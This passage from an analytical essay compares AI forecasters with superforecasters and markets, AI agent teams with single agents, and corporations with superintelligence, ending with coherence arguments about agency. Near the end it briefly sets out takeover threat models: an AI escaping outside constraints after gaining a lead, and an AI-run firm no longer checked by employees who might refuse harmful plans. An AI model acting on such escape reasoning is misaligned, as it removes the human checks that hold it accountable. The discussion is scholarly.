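Thirty-nine superforecasters made the human forecasts on one day in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have resolved, whereas some AI systems have answered thousands of later ones. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but the current AI systems did not answer the same questions as the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the superforecasters worked under severe time limits, and that AI developers now know how the institute produces its data questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in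 the outcome, but its objections to the design are fair. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

### Forecasters who can see the market price

On market questions, both the superforecasters and the AI systems in the main tournament could see a recent market price, so their forecasts were not independent of the market's. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, Dominus (2026) calculated the score someone would get by repeating that price.

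ForecastBench reports its results on an index where higher is better:

index = (1 − √(a + C)) × 100

For market questions, a is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's Brier score on the same questions, and C is the market's average Brier score over the whole question pool. In August 2026, C was about 0.077. The superforecasters had scored 0.083 on questions where the market scored 0.100, so a was −0.017 and their index was 75.6.

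| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Institute's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price they saw | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

A forecaster who always answered 50% would score about 50, so the baseline models contributed almost nothing of their own. Even after seeing the market price, they would have scored better by copying it. Their final score therefore mostly measures the market's capability. The same could be true of an employee who looks up the odds before making a forecast.

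Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market and found that 442 were significantly worse. This standard was slightly harder to meet than copying the price the forecasters saw, because it used the price ten days later, when the forecasts were due. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market on an ordinary significance test, and neither result remains significant after correcting for the 527 tests. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had already singled them out. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start, but it is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out for its high position on the same leaderboard.

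Comparing index scores from different dates can be misleading. Between April and August the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed, because the market's average error rose as more questions resolved, which raised C. A reader who compared the superforecasters' April score with Cassi's August score would rank the two in the wrong order.

Dominus describes a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI relying on market prices will move whenever the market does, and reports that superforecasters rightly held steady when the Federal Reserve gave no real signal. A few interest-rate decisions can't show who is better in general. But a forecaster that starts from the market price, whether machine or person, is a poor independent check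 on the market. For example, one superforecaster's written reasoning on ForecastBench was that the market price of 36% seemed about right.

### Forecasts made separately

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids part of this problem by hiding its professional forecasters' answers from the AI systems, or "bots". In spring 2026, ten professionals and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and scored the teams against each other. A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

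The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer round, again far from significantly different from zero. The best individuals were still human, with four of the ten professionals ahead of every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places in summer, down from nine in spring.

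In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Luck affects who wins such a large contest more than it affects a comparison of two teams, but the result fits the other evidence that the best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people.

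Ordinary people and crowds are easier for AI systems to match. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of research from Metaculus, puts bots ahead of the general public and close to the combined forecast of the Metaculus community. On ForecastBench, the median member of the public fell from 2nd place to 22nd in the year to October 2025.

A direct way to compare an AI with a market is to have the AI trade in it. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch made 6% on $100,000 in about three months by betting where its AI disagreed with prices on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is weak evidence that the AI is more accurate than the market, since the period is short and traders who lose money have less reason to publicise their results. The profit also depends on which questions the AI chose, and the AI could be less accurate than the market on all the others.

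These results concern questions such as whether a party will win an election, not conditional questions such as how that victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, and nobody has yet measured how far they have caught up. Prediction markets offer few conditional questions, partly because exchanges have to refund everyone if the condition isn't met.

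### When does a group beat its best member?

Metaculus also tried bot teams of different sizes. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The data were too noisy to show which of these sizes was best. Teams of 30 or more were clearly worse, and Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer. So adding members seems to help only while they are nearly as good as those already on the team.

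The average of a group's guesses beats its best member's guess only when the members' errors mostly cancel. Suppose four people guess the weight of a 100-gram object. If they say 70, 90, 120 and 140 grams, their errors mostly cancel, and the average of 105 is closer than any of the guesses. If they say 98, 120, 130 and 140, nearly all the error is in one direction, and the average of 122 is far worse than the best guess.

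AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reviews experiments on human groups going back to the 1920s. Groups usually did better, but the experiments mostly compared them with individuals in general, not with their own best member, who is much harder to beat. The last column of the table is therefore based on how each kind of task works, not on the experiments.

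| Kind of task | Example from the review | Can a group beat its best member? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs | Ten therapists see ten times as many patients as one | Yes in total, but not per hour of work |
| Estimates | Averaged guesses of an object's weight beat individual guesses | Only if the errors mostly cancel |
| Puzzles with answers that are easy to check | Groups of four solved more logic problems than individuals | Yes over many puzzles, if different members solve different ones |
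| Problems that need different people's knowledge | A hospital treats more illnesses than any one of its staff could | Yes, if the members share what they know |
| A single design | Groups were better at solving crosswords but not at making them | Often not |

Suppose each of four people has an independent 30% chance of solving any given puzzle. The chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If the group always recognises a correct answer, it will solve about 76% of the puzzles, compared with about 30% for each member. In the logic experiment Shaw published in 1932, most rejections came from members other than the one who proposed the idea, and the ideas these members rejected were mostly wrong.

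But this advantage doesn't require the four to work together. An experimenter who put them in separate rooms and collected the correct answers would also get 76%. A fair test of teamwork would compare the group with four people working alone, since both use the same amount of labour. Larger groups also don't always do better. In a 1952 experiment with the game of twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs. McHaney and colleagues found in 2015 that groups whose members had worked together before were better at detecting lies than newly formed groups.

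Communication is essential when people hold different pieces of the answer. Suppose three people each see a different coin and must say whether the total number of heads is odd. Seeing one or even two of the coins gives no information about this. If all three share what they saw, they can always answer correctly. If they vote without talking, each can only guess. The group that communicates therefore does better than its best member or any vote.

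### Teams of AI agents

Developers often run several AI agents as a team, with one agent directing the others or several debating the answer. A team uses more computing than a single agent, so a fair comparison must give both the same computing budget.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks and nine models. The agents and teams all had the same tools, prompts and limit on total steps. The table shows the change in success rate relative to a single agent.

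| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, the best kind of team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, because agents could investigate separate parts of a question at once. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. The agents then used much of their budget on messages.

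Limiting the number of steps doesn't equalize the amount of computing. Kim and colleagues measured coordination overheads of 58% to 515% relative to a single agent, so some of the gain in finance may come from extra computing. The software and command-line task sets had only 20 tasks per test, so small differences on them are unreliable. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Current agents are much stronger than the ones they tested, so teams may now help on fewer of these tasks and be more useful on harder ones.

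Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, fixed the number of *tokens* (words or word-fragments) that models could use to reason about questions that required linking several facts. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debating agents led single agents by 37.0% to 29.0%. At every larger budget, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best. With 500 tokens, for example, single agents averaged 39.0% and debating agents 38.0%.

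They support this with a result from information theory:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Y is the correct answer, C is everything the single agent can see, and M is the set of messages a team produces from C. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than C does, so an ideal single agent could do at least as well as an agent that sees only the messages. Real models sometimes overlook things in long documents, and a team that picks out the important parts could then do better. The inequality also assumes that the single agent has all the information, but in the coin example nobody has it all until the others speak.

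#### Talking or just voting

Another fair comparison gives one model several independent attempts and takes the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies to see how much this changes the results. According to the paper's figures for a 2025 study by Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average. A debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, and a vote among the agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. The debate's gain over a single attempt therefore doesn't show that discussion helped.

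In the studies that reported both comparisons, teams beat a single attempt in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they did no better than repeated attempts, or did worse. In eight of the nine studies, teams did worse on average than repeated attempts or a single agent with a matched budget. The average difference was about 4 percentage points. Six of the nine were sceptical audits of agent teams, so these figures don't show how often teams fail in general.

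Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also had five copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, debate multiple-choice questions for three rounds. This took 15 calls to the model but used as much compute as about 22 separate attempts, because the copies also read one another's messages. The debaters were right 56.7% of the time. A vote among 16 separate attempts used less compute and was right 58.1% of the time, but this difference is too small to show that voting is more accurate. All five debaters agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent attempts, so anyone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would be misled more often by the debaters.

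In a second task, each copy saw the same evidence for a wrong option and a different part of the evidence for the right one. Talking should help a group on this kind of problem.

| Setup | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One copy with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Random guessing among four options | 25.0% |
| Debate with irrelevant messages from other questions | 24.8% |
| Debate with real messages | 18.2% |
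| Vote among 30 separate attempts, at about the cost of the debate | 1.0% |

Debate did far better than voting, but worse than guessing. The same model nearly always found the answer when all the evidence was in one place. But the copies shared all of their private evidence in only 6% of cases, and most copies settled on the wrong option at the start. A larger model might share its evidence more reliably, but the experiment shows why a firm's knowledge can't simply be the sum of what its employees know.

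### A general factor for groups

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested whether groups that do well at one task are likely to do well at others, with the approach psychologists use to test for general intelligence in individuals. They randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on a range of tasks. In the second, 152 groups solved puzzles, negotiated, brainstormed and made moral decisions.

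Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained about 43% of the variation in the first study. Woolley and colleagues called this factor *c*, for collective intelligence. It was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or to the intelligence of its smartest member. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading other people's emotions and shared speaking turns more equally.

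In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data from this and later studies and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They argued that the correlations could arise because some groups made little effort on anything. Whether that undermines *c* depends on what *c* is supposed to measure. Getting people to work is part of an organisation's capability, as the example of the tax office showed. But a volunteer who is bored in a laboratory may work hard in a paid job, so low effort in the experiment wouldn't predict much about a real team.

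Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, replied in 2021 with a much larger analysis. They combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. How members worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did. The analysis is stronger evidence that the factor exists in small groups doing laboratory tasks. We can't infer from it whether a group with a high *c* would beat a good individual or an AI agent, because the factor comes from differences between groups. The finding also doesn't extend to markets, where traders may never speak to one another.

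### Universal tests in practice

A universal test would avoid choosing tasks that suit one kind of system. In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues built a small test on the principles of Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, a measure that averages success over many environments. The player moved between a few connected cells, where one object left rewards and another left penalties, and had to learn to collect the rewards. The researchers gave the test to 20 people and to Q-learning, a simple algorithm that records how much reward each action has led to.

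The people and the algorithm got similar scores, but the people could also hold a conversation, plan a journey and learn a trade, none of which the algorithm could do. The result therefore casts more doubt on the test than on the people. One likely reason for the similar scores is that the test kept people from using almost everything they know about objects, language and one another. This was fair in that neither side had useful prior knowledge, but it took away much of what makes people capable, so success in these environments was a poor guide to success elsewhere, even though nobody had chosen them to favour the algorithm.

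In 2016, Nader Chmait and colleagues published a broad set of results from a related test on groups of simulated agents. They found that the difficulty of the environment, the way the agents communicated, and the size and organisation of the group each affected how well a group did, and that the effect of one often depended on the others. The agents were simple programs in a grid, so the exact results may not carry over to firms or language models. But even when all the systems were software and took the same test, the advantage of groups over individuals was not fixed, so the researchers could not have expressed it as one number.

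## Are corporations and markets already superintelligent?

Superintelligence usually means an intellect far better than the best human minds at almost everything. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave a definition of this kind and excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but in Bostrom's view they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a person. Nobody can have a conversation with the scientific community, for example. Other writers think that companies, markets and governments qualify, or that they are similar enough to a superintelligence to change how we should think about AI.

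### The case for yes

In *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, Benthall (2012) argued that organisations are intelligent because they have a lot of optimisation power and, at least in economists' models, preferences. Benthall counted an organisation's computers as part of it, and added that organisations can improve their own thinking by hiring analysts, buying computing power and funding AI research.

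Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher whom Benthall quotes, thought organisations were not versatile enough to count as superintelligent. A company may be better than most people at digging oil wells, but it won't also be the best at composing novels, proving theorems and trading shares. He added that each brain in an organisation has to fit inside a skull, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse.

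Benthall replied that we should judge an organisation only on the skills its goals require, and that many organisations already have warehouses full of computers. The first reply sets a low standard, which Deep Blue would easily meet because its only goal was to win at chess. The second reply has become stronger as firms have started using AI, but much of those firms' intelligence may belong to the AI.

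A commenter objected that organisations suffer severe diminishing returns as they grow. Someone answered, "Yet they rule the world anyway." Both can be right, because a government can have enormous power without thinking much better than its officials do.

The economist Glen Weyl defines superintelligence more broadly. In a 2025 talk, he said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are superintelligences because they have capabilities that individuals lack (*Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, Harvard Gazette). His summary of the talk, *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For* (Berkman Klein Center), also includes markets. One of his examples is Kaizen, a Japanese system in which factory workers received selected information about the whole production process. This helped them improve their own steps, although none of them knew everything that goes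 into a car.

A capability that no member has alone is not enough to make a group superintelligent, since two people can carry a piano that neither could carry alone. Weyl also expects an intelligent system to monitor its own functioning and respond to new information according to an internal logic. A firm with accountants and a board does this, but it is less clear what does the monitoring in a market.

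Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, extends an argument he and Cosma Shalizi made in *The Economist*. Markets and bureaucracies process more information than any person could take in. A car maker doesn't need to know how to mine lithium, because the price of a battery already reflects the cost of mining it. Officials can deal with millions of strangers by sorting them into a few categories. Shalizi argued in 2012 that the "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence is supposed to overtake humanity, began two centuries ago with the rise of these systems.

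Farrell thinks large language models belong in the same group, because they condense what huge numbers of people have written. But he says none of these systems is intelligent or able to make choices on its own behalf, so he would not call any of them superintelligent. This view was easier to defend for the chatbots of 2023 than for agents that now work through long tasks on their own.

Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, discusses goals more than abilities. Elon Musk had described an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang, a science fiction writer, thought this AI behaved just like a technology company, and that both lack insight, the ability to ask whether a plan is a good idea. The people who run corporations presumably have insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them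 for using it. Chiang concluded that fears of superintelligent AI reflect the people who hold them rather than a real threat.

Scott Alexander accepts much of this comparison in his Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. Facebook's employees know that people value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on this knowledge, and a superintelligent AI might similarly understand human values without caring about them. But Alexander rejects the conclusion that we needn't worry about AI. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that is no reason to think engineers will never build the plants. Some readers replied that Chiang's real subject was the danger of capitalism. Alexander's objection doesn't refute that point, because companies can be dangerous whether or not AI is.

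### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms, which Katja Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 5*:

- A *speed superintelligence* can do what a person can do, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that work together.
- A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that are beyond people in practice, much as people can do tasks that are beyond other animals.

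AISafety.info says that corporations come closest to collective superintelligence. They can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because people can divide such work into pieces. But they don't meet Bostrom's definition. According to the EA Forum's reference entry, he requires a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform every current cognitive system across many very general domains. Today's firms are themselves current systems, so they can't qualify, however capable they are. Bostrom accepts that modern humanity might seem close to superintelligent by Pleistocene standards. Because the threshold changes with the date, it isn't much help in judging when a system becomes dangerous or useful.

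#### Speed

Firms can finish large jobs quickly only if people can work on the parts at the same time. In a simple model:

time = days of work that must happen in sequence + (days of work that people can share ÷ number of people)

Suppose a project has 100 days of sequential work and 10,000 days of work that can be divided among workers. A firm with 100 people needs 200 days, and one with 10,000 people still needs 101. A team of 100 AI agents that each work ten times as fast as a person would need only 20 days, because they also speed up the sequential part.

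Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, distinguishes *throughput*, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from *latency*, how long one piece of work takes. Posting a disk full of data has high throughput, but the first file takes days to arrive. A large firm is similar. Grace notes that if someone steals chewing gum from the retailer Target, an employee can respond immediately, but no faster than any other person would. Any thinking by the company as a whole happened when it set its procedures, perhaps months or years earlier. Miles believes this slowness is a big reason governments can control corporations.

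#### Quality

Quality is harder to compare. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, but nobody can test this. In an online debate about markets, one participant imagined 15 cats trading with each other. Together the cats have about as many connections between brain cells as one person, but it is hard to believe trading would let them learn abstract mathematics.

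In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that corporations far outperform their best members at some tasks but not others. Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played Go in 2010, it would probably have picked its strongest player, done little better than that player alone, and lost to the world champion. Experiments also show that the advantage of human groups over individuals depends on the task. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that corporations are often worse strategists than their own chief executives. Much of his case depends on this claim, but he provides no measurements to support it.

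Miles uses a model to show why more people may not help much with strategy. The quality of each person's idea is a random number with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the group always picks its best idea. The best idea then averages about 111 for two people, 150 for 100 people and 165 for 1,000, so the last 900 people add only about 15 points. Miles quotes smaller gains from his simulation, but they also level off.

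Even this model overstates the group's ability, because colleagues often have similar ideas and someone has to recognise the best one. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo made a famous move that a commentator took for a mistake. A committee of human players would probably have rejected it. A firm doesn't have to recognise the best idea in advance if it can test ideas cheaply, but it can't try out a merger several times before deciding.

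### Errors an outsider can predict

Yudkowsky's main objection to calling corporations superintelligent relies on *relative efficiency*. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, he defines a system as efficient relative to an observer in a domain if it makes no real error there that the observer could systematically predict in advance.

*Epistemic efficiency* is about estimates. If X is the true value and A is the system's estimate, one can write it as:

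the average of (X − A), given everything the observer knows = 0

A superintelligence might not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But we shouldn't expect to know that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could use our reasoning to correct the estimate.

An efficient estimate can still be far from the truth. Anyone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is efficient relative to everyone who can't see how it will land, and this takes almost no intelligence. Efficiency relative to an observer is impressive only if the domain is difficult and the observer knows a lot about it. Yudkowsky says a system efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain would almost surely be superintelligent.

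*Instrumental efficiency* is about strategies:

U(the system's strategy) ≥ U(the best strategy the observer can think of)

U is a plan's expected utility according to the system's own preferences. Suppose someone predicts that an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips will follow a plan expected to make a million, and we can think of a plan expected to make two million. If the AI is instrumentally efficient relative to us, the prediction is probably wrong. If the AI does follow the first plan, either our plan has a hidden flaw or the AI's plan is better than it looks.

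An ordinary chess player should treat a good chess program this way and assume that its strange moves are strong. When Yudkowsky wrote the article in the mid-2010s, he did not think chess programs were efficient relative to the best human players, who might still find a better move. Programs have improved since then.

#### Markets

The short-run prices of heavily traded shares come close to epistemic efficiency. If traders can see that a share is too cheap, they buy it, which raises the price until the error is gone. According to the *efficient markets hypothesis*, prices already reflect the available information. Yudkowsky says that no one can reliably predict 10% changes over a month in the share prices of the large American companies in the S&P 500. Prices sometimes change that much, so the market can be badly wrong, but people can't reliably tell in advance when it is.

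A good record doesn't easily refute this. Suppose someone sells options, contracts that oblige the seller to pay out if a share price moves far enough. On average, the seller gains $1,000 in 49 months out of 50 and loses $49,000 in the other. The strategy breaks even in the long run but has a 62% chance of going two years without a loss.

Market efficiency also depends on the observer. An executive who knows about a secret merger may be able to predict a price jump that the public can't. Prediction markets with few traders are probably less efficient than the stock market, but most entries on ForecastBench still did worse than prediction market prices.

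No market has achieved instrumental efficiency, because a price is an estimate and doesn't choose a strategy. Yudkowsky's example is the design of a nuclear power plant that uses liquid fluoride thorium fuel. Suppose someone spends $100 million to attract traders to a market meant to produce the design. Before trading starts, an engineer presents a design and says it is worth $5 billion. If the market were instrumentally efficient relative to the engineer, its final design would be worth at least $5 billion, unless the engineer's estimate was too high. Nobody knows how to create a market like that. Traders could price designs that engineers had submitted, which might help an investor choose one, but the prices would not create a better design.

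The wider economy designs power plants through firms that compete for profit. If any firm were instrumentally efficient, we could get the best design anyone can imagine by offering it a well-written contract, but economic theory does not predict that this would work.

#### Corporations

Corporations have neither kind of efficiency relative to well-informed outsiders. Very few use internal prediction markets to improve their forecasts, and Yudkowsky suggests on Arbital that this may be because the results often embarrass overconfident managers. Outsiders can often identify a strategic mistake years before the company corrects it, as when a share price rises immediately after the board fires the chief executive.

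A company can be inefficient and still have an efficient share price. Suppose a company would be worth $11 billion with a competent chief executive and is worth $10 billion with the current one, and traders see a 20% chance that the board will make the change. The shares will be worth about $10.2 billion. If the board fires the executive, their value rises by about 8%. Traders knew about the mistake and priced it correctly, but they couldn't profit by fixing it because they didn't control the board. A bidder could buy the whole company and replace the executive, but shareholders who expected this would demand a higher price.

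Whether a firm is efficient depends on whom it is compared with. Most passengers could not improve on Boeing's wing designs, so Boeing may be instrumentally efficient relative to them in that domain. A reply to Yudkowsky published on AI Impacts argues that, even if no corporation is efficient relative to the best other institutions, we might learn from cases in which people tried to constrain an institution that later outperformed them.

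### Does a superintelligence have to be better at everything?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky under the article on efficiency. He took epistemic efficiency to mean roughly "smarter in every way", and said that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on it. People usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in *some* ways. He argued that moving from "some" to "every" doesn't change the nature of the safety problem or of the system's economic value. It does make it harder for people to do anything useful themselves, but people don't have this in mind when they compare AI with corporations. Being smarter in every way would therefore be enough to produce many of the effects people care about, but almost none of those effects require it.

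Christiano accepted that a corporation might not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, but he thought this mattered little to the comparison. He saw the disagreement as largely about a word, and as a missed opportunity to explain AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Organisations have a similar problem, and he expected many solutions for AI to work for them too. He also thought people reason better about AI when they imagine an idealised corporation instead of an idealised human, though neither is a great model.

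He considered alignment much more important for AI than for organisations, but said he would think so even if corporations were efficient. He thought Yudkowsky's real objection was that AI will become far more powerful than corporations and won't have their peculiar mix of abilities. He added that assuming an AI is smarter in every way only makes the safety problem easier. He was willing to start from the weaker assumption that an AI is efficient relative to an average college graduate.

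Yudkowsky answered that enough cognitive power would very plausibly produce efficiency, and that market prices and game-playing programs are familiar examples of it. He said people can also cite efficiency as a short reply to anyone who predicts that a powerful AI will make a mistake a human could avoid, and that it is one of several properties that distinguish important superintelligences from much weaker things such as corporations. He conceded that people often assume efficiency when their conclusion requires far less, but said that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain is irrelevant, because it couldn't even play superhuman chess.

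Christiano is right that the comparison between corporations and advanced AI can hold even if corporations fail the test. An AI that could break into any bank's computers would be dangerous even if it wrote bad novels. Yudkowsky's chess example gives his view little support, because it requires efficiency in only one domain, and Boeing may meet that standard relative to most people. But Christiano's reply doesn't show that corporations and advanced AI are alike in the ways that matter for safety, which depends on their actual abilities and on what limits them.

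### Which disagreements are about the word?

Several of the disagreements disappear once each side states its definition.

| Meaning of "superintelligent" | A large firm | A heavily traded market |
|---|---|---|
| Has capabilities that no person has alone | Yes | Yes |
| Far better than people at the skills its own goals require | Sometimes | Unclear, since the market as a whole has no single goal |
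| Much smarter than the best humans in almost every field | No | No |
| Vastly better than every current system in many general domains | No | No |
| Makes no error in any domain that people could predict | No | No, although its short-run prices come close |

Even if Weyl and Yudkowsky agreed on every entry in this table, they would still disagree about which meaning of "superintelligent" is most useful, and new evidence about Boeing wouldn't settle that disagreement.

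Other disagreements are factual. Yudkowsky lists several advantages an advanced AI could have over a corporation. It could improve its own basic algorithms, whereas a company can't redesign its employees' brains. It could think much faster, and solve problems that need one very large mind instead of many people talking to one another. It could also run more copies of itself, which he expects to cooperate perfectly. That is doubtful, since identical copies of a model in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debate experiment rarely shared all their evidence. However, that model was much weaker than the AI Yudkowsky had in mind.

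Corporations also face limits that have little to do with intelligence. Governments, customers and other companies of similar strength constrain them from outside, and their employees have goals of their own. If a manager had a rival's chief executive killed, the company might benefit, but the manager would risk prison. Even a tobacco company's employees would object to a plan that killed everyone. Yudkowsky argues that an AI could escape the outside limits if it gained a large enough lead. For example, a project two months ahead might extend its lead enormously once its AI could do research much faster than people. The history of corporations can't settle whether this would happen, because it depends on how AI develops.

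The factual comparison is also getting harder, because many firms now use AI. Miles avoided this by assuming that corporations don't use AI. A firm that let AI agents make its decisions could react faster than its managers can, and it would depend less on employees who might refuse to carry out a harmful plan.

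## Must a highly capable process be an agent?

Some very capable processes are not agents. Natural selection produced the eye without planning, and a heavily traded market sets prices that almost nobody can improve on, although the market as a whole has no goal. It is less clear whether a system could do most of what people do, including long jobs in unfamiliar conditions, without being an agent.

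Claims that link high capability to agency differ in strength. Agency could be *useful*, because it improves results on some tasks; *likely*, because developers prefer it or training methods tend to produce it; or *necessary*, because nobody could build a broadly capable system without it.

### Coherence arguments

According to *coherence arguments*, a system with inconsistent preferences will waste things it values. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They are about to get a mushroom slice and pay a penny to have pineapple instead. They then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, and end up with the original slice and a penny less. This is a *dominated strategy*, because refusing every swap would have been strictly better.

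Similar reasoning leads to a utility function. Suppose a hospital administrator cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If the administrator spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one life, but refuses to spend $100,000 on a dialysis machine that would save three, moving the money would save more lives. Apart from complications with options too large for the budget, a plan that avoids such waste must put a consistent price on a life, even if the administrator never thinks of one. Yudkowsky concludes that if something does as well as possible by its own standards, we can view it as having consistent utilities. He accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but adds that people may not be able to see a powerful AI's remaining mistakes.

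Having a utility function in this sense may reveal little about how a system behaves. A robot that twitches at random maximises a utility function that gives 1 to its exact sequence of twitches and 0 to every other sequence. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses an objection of this kind from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, that if "goal-directed" is consistent with any behaviour, being goal-directed can't imply that a system is dangerous. The article still concludes that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, since a system that wastes resources has a reason to change.

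That force may be weak, and the changes may not help. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a critique of arguments that AI threatens human existence, Grace (2022) imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The system notices that something is wrong and lowers the value of oranges to that of pears, but its preferences are still circular.

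The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a more basic objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. He found that none of the theorems usually cited states that a system must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, assumes that the system can compare any two options.

Real preferences can be incomplete. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. If they had been indifferent, the extra dollar would have made them prefer the egg.

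Someone with a gap like this could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and be a dollar poorer. But their preferences don't force them to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Someone who follows it keeps the album. He shows that if an agent has transitive preferences, knows which offers are coming and can plan ahead, this policy protects it from such exploitation without ever making it act against its preferences.

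Coherence arguments give a reason to think that consistency is useful, and some reason to expect more of it in systems that can change themselves. They don't show that a capable system must have a utility function or must plan.

### A committee without a utility function

A group can also avoid waste without having a single utility function. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth showed in *Why Subagents?* that a committee can represent any consistent preferences over a finite set of options, even if those preferences don't rank every pair of options. Each member has a utility function, and the committee makes a change only if nobody objects. Wentworth sees a market in the same way, because traders accept only deals that don't make them worse off. What the market does next depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, who never spontaneously decide to redistribute it.

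A later post, *Why Not Subagents?*, provides a two-member example. David and John share a pizza, and either can veto a swap.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David would both swap mushroom for pepperoni. But John vetoes any swap from either of those to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to either of them. A single utility function would have to give anchovy the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni while giving pepperoni more than mushroom, which is impossible. Yet no series of swaps can bring the committee back to a topping it gave up, because every swap it accepts makes both members better off.

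Wentworth wrote the later post because the researcher Nate Soares had convinced him that such a committee still loses out. Suppose David and John are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, someone offers them anchovy, and if they have anchovy, someone offers them pepperoni. Without an agreement, one of them vetoes whichever swap is offered, so David's expected utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If they agree beforehand not to use these vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which raises David's expected utility to 2.5 and John's to 2.

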